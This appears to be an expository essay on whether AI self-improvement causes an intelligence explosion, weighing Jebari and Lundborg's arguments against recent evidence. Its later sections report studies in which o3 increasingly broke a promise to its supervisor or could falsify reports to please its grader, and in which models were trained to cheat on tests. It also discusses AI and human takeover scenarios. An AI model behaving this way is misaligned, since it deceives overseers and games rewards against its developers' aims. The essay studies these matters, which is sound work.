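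- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes but not the rest, it can become at most ten times faster.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings and weather prediction.

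He also objects to Bostrom's use of Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Bostrom assumes that roughly constant effort produced this growth. According to economists Thorstad cites, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept pace only by spending far more.

These are good reasons to doubt that machines will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but weaker reasons to doubt that they will soon overtake people at all. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and overtaking people might not require going much further.

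Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, think acceleration is more likely. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. Training a leading model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. These delays make an extremely sudden transition unlikely, but progress could still accelerate despite them.

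Whether AI progress speeds up depends on how much research output grows when research input doubles. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model, the next doubling of input takes twice as much work, but AI can now supply 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as much labour, so it takes about 87% as long as the last one and progress speeds up. It would take about 50% longer at the low end of the range, slowing progress, and only about a sixth as long at the high end. This range is compatible with almost any view about an intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% with better chips as well, and 90% with all three loops. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

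Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what would make growth explosive in the mathematical sense. A common model relates the rate at which an AI's ability *A* grows to its current level:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doesn't think anyone in the field expects that literally, and he takes a singularity as a sign that the model must fail before that time. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If the rate is *A* log *A*, for example, ability grows as a double exponential but stays finite at every date.

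His main point is about generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can't reach a singularity unless this time falls rapidly towards zero. In the accelerating case in the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. If every doubling requires a new model, and training one always takes at least three months, the first ten doublings take 4.7 years instead of 4.5. After that, ability grows sixteenfold a year. A minimum generation time therefore prevents a singularity but barely lengthens the period in which machines overtake people.

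Similarly, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

### What researchers have observed so far

Jebari and Lundborg wrote before there was much evidence about AI speeding up AI research, but there is now some. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

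The main estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. It is therefore more certain that growth has sped up than by how much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

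OpenAI's figures show uneven progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, Udinmwen reports. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

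This unevenness makes bottlenecks important. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would go only 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real effect could be quite different, because the tasks people give to agents are probably not typical and agents also speed up work they can't finish alone.

So far, machines have been overtaking people task by task over months and years. That fits Jebari and Lundborg's prediction better than it fits a takeoff within hours or days, but it doesn't rule out Bostrom's "moderate" takeoff, which could also last for years. If the pace of progress has really doubled, a transition that would have taken ten years will take five, and less if the pace doubles again.

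### Does a slow transition mean that people stay in control?

A slow transition would help. Thorstad points out that it would give rival projects time to compete for power and humanity time to learn and react, so a single AI system would be less likely to dominate the world. But people can fail to control slow processes too. Governments have not stopped climate change, for example, although it has been gradual and well measured for decades.

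People also need to know how far the transition has gone, which is hard even for those with the best data. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its statement, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

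METR could find this out because Anthropic gave it access, but other outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is sensible, since helping competitors could speed up the transition further. But the redactions also mean that governments and the public have to rely on a few people's judgement about how much time they have.

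Ord adds that self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to understand and respond. Ten years of warning would help less if institutions needed fifteen to prepare. He mentions monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses at certain levels as possible responses. If such measures worked, the slow pace would result from human control rather than make it possible.

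Even a company that controls its AI perfectly might use it to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this risk of "human takeover" separately from the risk that AI itself takes over. The speed of the transition may affect the risk of human takeover. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, probably in the United States. A slower one that also depended on chip factories and robots would spread power across more countries and companies. No single owner could then easily dominate the others, but more of them would have to agree before anybody could slow down.

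Jebari and Lundborg claim only that human organisations *could* control AI, and these objections don't refute that. Their advice to work on controlling AI also still holds, because extra time helps only if people use it.

### Jebari's statements since 2020

Jebari and Lundborg returned to the subject in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), mainly to argue that a narrow AI can't turn itself into a general agent. In a preprint of that paper, they define intelligence as the ability to change the world to attain one's goals, which is much closer to what they had earlier called techne. They also accept that people couldn't simply switch off a superintelligent general agent, because it might predict the attempt and act first. They are still optimistic, because they think people have a realistic chance of limiting the creation of such agents. They conclude that monitoring and guiding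 the development of AI is feasible and desirable, and warn against complacency.

This position is more cautious than the one in the 2018 paper. If people can't switch off the finished machine, they have to exercise most of their control before anyone builds it. Jebari is still examining the assumptions behind the debate as part of the project Eva Erman leads. In his 2025 paper with Adler, the outcome also depends on politics. Without the world system of governance they expect, rival states could spend the extra years of a gradual transition racing each other.

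## Can a narrow AI turn itself into a general agent?

If people have to exercise most of their control before anyone builds a dangerous machine, they need to know whether one could appear by accident. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg rule out the possibility that a narrow AI, such as a chess program, could turn itself into a general agent. A general agent can pursue its goals in many different kinds of situation.

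They distinguish two scenarios:

- **Spontaneous emergence:** a narrow AI becomes a general agent as a by-product of its own self-improvement. Jebari and Lundborg think this is impossible.
- **Accidental emergence:** developers build a general agent while believing it to be a narrow one. Jebari and Lundborg think this is unlikely, but they don't try to show it.

The preprint of *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* dates from December 2019. Jebari and Lundborg revised the text before its publication in October 2020, but kept the same conclusion. The definitions, examples and replies below come from the preprint, except for one definition of intelligence that critics found in the published version.

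### Beliefs, desires and agents

Jebari and Lundborg start from the belief-desire model, the most widely accepted philosophical account of action. Beliefs represent the world, and desires are motivations or instructions about what to achieve in it. More accurate beliefs don't by themselves give an agent anything to pursue. To desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, which doesn't require feeling anything.

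Beliefs and desires also have different "directions of fit". A belief should fit the world, so someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window. A desire is satisfied when the world fits it, and looking out of the window can't show someone that they ought to want rain. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that the world can reinforce an agent's beliefs, but only the agent's other desires can reinforce its desires.

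Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour is easier to predict that way. Even a thermostat therefore counts as an agent, though a very specialised one. Its only desire is to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain value, and it has no desire about the temperature of the room itself. It will switch on the air conditioning even if the sun is shining on the thermometer, and it will never close the blinds. A dog is much more general, because its desires can direct its behaviour in many different situations.

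Jebari and Lundborg call desires like the dog's "productive", meaning that they can usually combine with beliefs to produce new desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby will want to eat the salad. Productivity and generality are both matters of degree.

Neither is the same as intelligence. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays chess better than any human, so Jebari and Lundborg call it superintelligent at chess. Cats are very general but not superintelligent at anything.

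### Why AlphaZero would stay narrow

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. By itself, an agent can acquire new desires only from desires it already has.
3. A desire that an agent derives in this way is never more productive than its source.
4. Self-improvement therefore can't turn a narrow agent into a general one.

AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. From this it can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, which is less productive than the original desire. It can't derive a desire to find opponents, because it doesn't desire to win chess matches. If it desired to win matches and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

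The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI instructed to make as many paperclips as possible. Its desire is far more productive than AlphaZero's, though it sounds just as narrow. If the machine believed that people would try to stop it, it could acquire a desire to get rid of them. It could even acquire a desire to beat AlphaZero at chess if that led to more paperclips, whereas AlphaZero could never acquire a desire to make paperclips, no matter how good it became at chess.

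The third step seems to conflict with a well-known argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and by Bostrom. They hold that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since these help with nearly everything. Similarly, someone who wants one particular painting has a reason to want money, and a desire for money can direct many more kinds of behaviour than an interest in one painting seems to.

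Jebari and Lundborg could reply that a desire's productivity includes everything it can produce. If the desire for the painting can lead to a desire for money, it was already at least as productive as the desire for money. This reply makes the third step true by definition, but it also means that nobody can judge how productive a desire is by how narrow its goal sounds. A desire to win a single game of chess would be very productive in a machine that knew that more computing power would help and had some way to get it.

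AlphaZero has no beliefs about anything beyond the board and can do nothing except make moves, so it doesn't seek computing power. It may therefore stay narrow because it lacks knowledge and options, and self-improvement could change both. Jebari and Lundborg could answer, as they do about the thermostat, that AlphaZero's real desire is even more specific than "reach a winning position". That is plausible for AlphaZero, but somebody would have to find out what a more complicated machine really desires before calling it narrow.

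The published version of *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* notes that people concerned about superintelligence also seem to accept the belief-desire model, and cites a 2018 paper by Häggström on Omohundro and Bostrom's framework. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which machines have productive desires.

### The objections Jebari and Lundborg consider

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer scores points when its character saves sheep from a wolf. The wolf can kill the character, so the computer learns to avoid the wolf, and Tegmark concludes that the computer has acquired a desire for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves gives the highest score, and that it would not avoid a different predator.

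Whether a trained system would avoid a different predator depends on the system and has to be tested. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and observed the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that agents often show unintended goal-directed behaviour outside the conditions they trained in. In a well-known earlier example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. This partly supports Jebari and Lundborg, because the agent hadn't acquired the goal an observer would have ascribed to it, although it had acquired another goal that nobody chose.

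Another objection is that robots differ from AlphaZero because they act in the real world. A robotic lawnmower might learn that sticks get in its way, and then want to remove the tree that drops them. Jebari and Lundborg reply that real robots have much more specific desires than people imagine. A Roomba vacuum cleaner follows rules such as changing direction when it bumps into something, and has no desire for a clean room. This is a good reply about the Roomba, but it gives little reason to think the same is true of a robot that learns to carry out many different spoken requests.

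Jebari and Lundborg argue that an animal generalises from one painful experience to many similar dangers, whereas a program penalised for losing at chess would need new programming to learn Tetris. This is their answer to the suggestion that pain is a simple signal that can produce general behaviour.

Natural selection turned very simple organisms into general agents, but Jebari and Lundborg argue that this took billions of years and that the organisms didn't do it by themselves, because selection pressure acted as a kind of external programmer. They accept that an AI could become more general in this way without human involvement, but expect it to be very slow unless researchers guide it.

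The most difficult case is their own example of "Iron Ore AI". Its developers instruct it to produce pig iron from iron ore. It knows very little, so they take it for a specialised machine. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that a lot of ore lies under towns, that the best way to get it is to remove the towns, and that the residents will object. It then starts planning how to stop them from interfering.

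According to Jebari and Lundborg, Iron Ore AI was a general agent from the beginning, like a dog, and only its low intelligence hid this. They think that only somebody who wanted a general agent would be likely to build such a machine. But the developers in the example would see an apparently narrow machine become general as it improves, exactly as they would in spontaneous emergence. One critic called the category circular because nobody can tell which machines belong to it without trying them. That is a little unfair, since the paper defines productivity independently of danger, but it gives developers no way to measure productivity in advance.

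### Can training create desires?

Another critic argued that the published version misquotes a definition of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The published version refers to an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals in a wide range of environments, whereas Legg and Hutter wrote about achieving goals in general. By their definition, a program that can pursue only one goal isn't highly intelligent, however well it pursues that goal. The misquoted definition has the odd consequence that a rock with the goal of never doing anything could be superintelligent, since it would achieve this better than any human, who eventually has to eat and sleep.

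The critic is right that this stretches the word "intelligence" too far, but the main argument still holds. Jebari and Lundborg could instead say that AlphaZero is "extremely good at chess" and keep all four steps. The critic also thinks that crediting thermostats with desires adds nothing, but regards this as mostly a dispute about words.

The critic's objection to the second step is more serious. If an AI can acquire desires only from earlier desires, it is unclear how it gets its first one. A program that learns to play the video game StarCraft starts as a network with random settings and no desires. A training algorithm then adjusts the settings until the program plays to win, which gives it a desire that it didn't derive from an earlier one.

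Jebari and Lundborg allow that desires can come from an external influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, and they could count training as one. But developers create and improve AI systems mainly by training them. If training is external, the argument doesn't cover the process most likely to produce a general agent. The other critic added that a language model might learn to behave like an agent because it has to predict text written by people, who are agents.

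It is also unclear what makes training external. If the network and the training algorithm are separate systems, the algorithm gives the network its desires. But the same process inside the computer counts as a system giving itself new desires if the two are parts of one system. The difference between spontaneous and accidental emergence may then depend only on where we draw the agent's boundary. Jebari and Lundborg could say that the combined system is already a general agent, because the algorithm could train the network for many tasks. But then the passage they cite from Bostrom doesn't describe spontaneous emergence either, since it is about agents that arise from "powerful search processes".

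The boundary matters more when AI systems help train other AI systems. Suppose a narrow AI for improving software redesigns its own training to include a wide variety of new tasks, because this makes it better at its job. The new version might acquire productive desires that the old one neither had nor wanted. The second and third steps only limit which desires an agent can derive from its existing ones. Spontaneous emergence, as Jebari and Lundborg define it, is a by-product, and an agent can cause a by-product without desiring it. They are probably right about AlphaZero, which has no way to redesign its training, but they haven't shown that no narrow AI could become general.

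### Aims that AI systems acquire in training

Jebari and Lundborg cite Robin Hanson's view that developers seem unlikely to build general agency into AI explicitly. Companies have since done so, for instance with the coding agents that now carry out research tasks at OpenAI. This fits Jebari and Lundborg's expectation that general agents would come from deliberate design. Recent evidence is harder to reconcile with their claim that machines do what they have been instructed to do, even when the result surprises people.

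Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether AI models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. This is hard to observe. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please it behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed about the grader:

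1. They generated thousands of documents about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

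The measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of style *A* when the grader prefers *A*) − (rate of style *A* when the other authority prefers *A*)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what the authorities preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. In terms of the belief-desire model, the experiment changes a model's beliefs and uses the resulting changes in behaviour to infer its desires.

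The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from successive stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

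They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

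| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the columns is more informative than the rates, because the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

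A desire to do whatever the grader rewards is very productive in Jebari and Lundborg's sense. It produces a desire to use single quotation marks in an AI that believes the grader likes them, and a desire to break a promise in one that believes the grader rewards finished tasks. New beliefs about the grader changed what the late version of o3 did, so it hadn't just memorised a sequence of moves, as Jebari and Lundborg thought the computer in Tegmark's game had. o3's developers also hadn't instructed it to put the grader's wishes above their own.

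This isn't spontaneous emergence, because OpenAI did the training and o3 could already handle many kinds of task. It is closer to accidental emergence, except that the developers knew they were building something general and were mistaken only about its aims.

The main result also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have produced no such tendency, or the documents may not have affected its behaviour enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method can't easily distinguish these explanations. They did find larger gaps in two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that made them cheat on programming tests. In one test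 of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

Varied training may make this tendency more likely. Working out what the grader will reward can help with almost every task, while a trick that works on one task is often useless on the next. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that reward-seeking can come to dominate when training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first. If the same holds for real systems, developers who train an AI on many tasks to make it more capable may also make it more likely to acquire a general aim they didn't choose.

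*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea on small language models with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait *z* from one generation to the next, where *w* is reproductive success and *w̄* is its average:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Traits correlated with reward become more common, even when the reward function doesn't include them. A trait that never appears in the model's answers can't spread.

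Suppose that 10% of a model's answers show some trait, and that each round of training favours these answers by a factor of 1.5. After one round the share is 14%, and after ten it is over 85%. If none of the answers show the trait at the start, the share stays at zero.

Jebari and Lundborg thought natural selection was too slow to make AI general unless researchers guided it. Training is selection guided by researchers, which is why it can be so fast. But researchers choose only what to reward, and other traits can spread along with the ones they reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that developers can address its cause.
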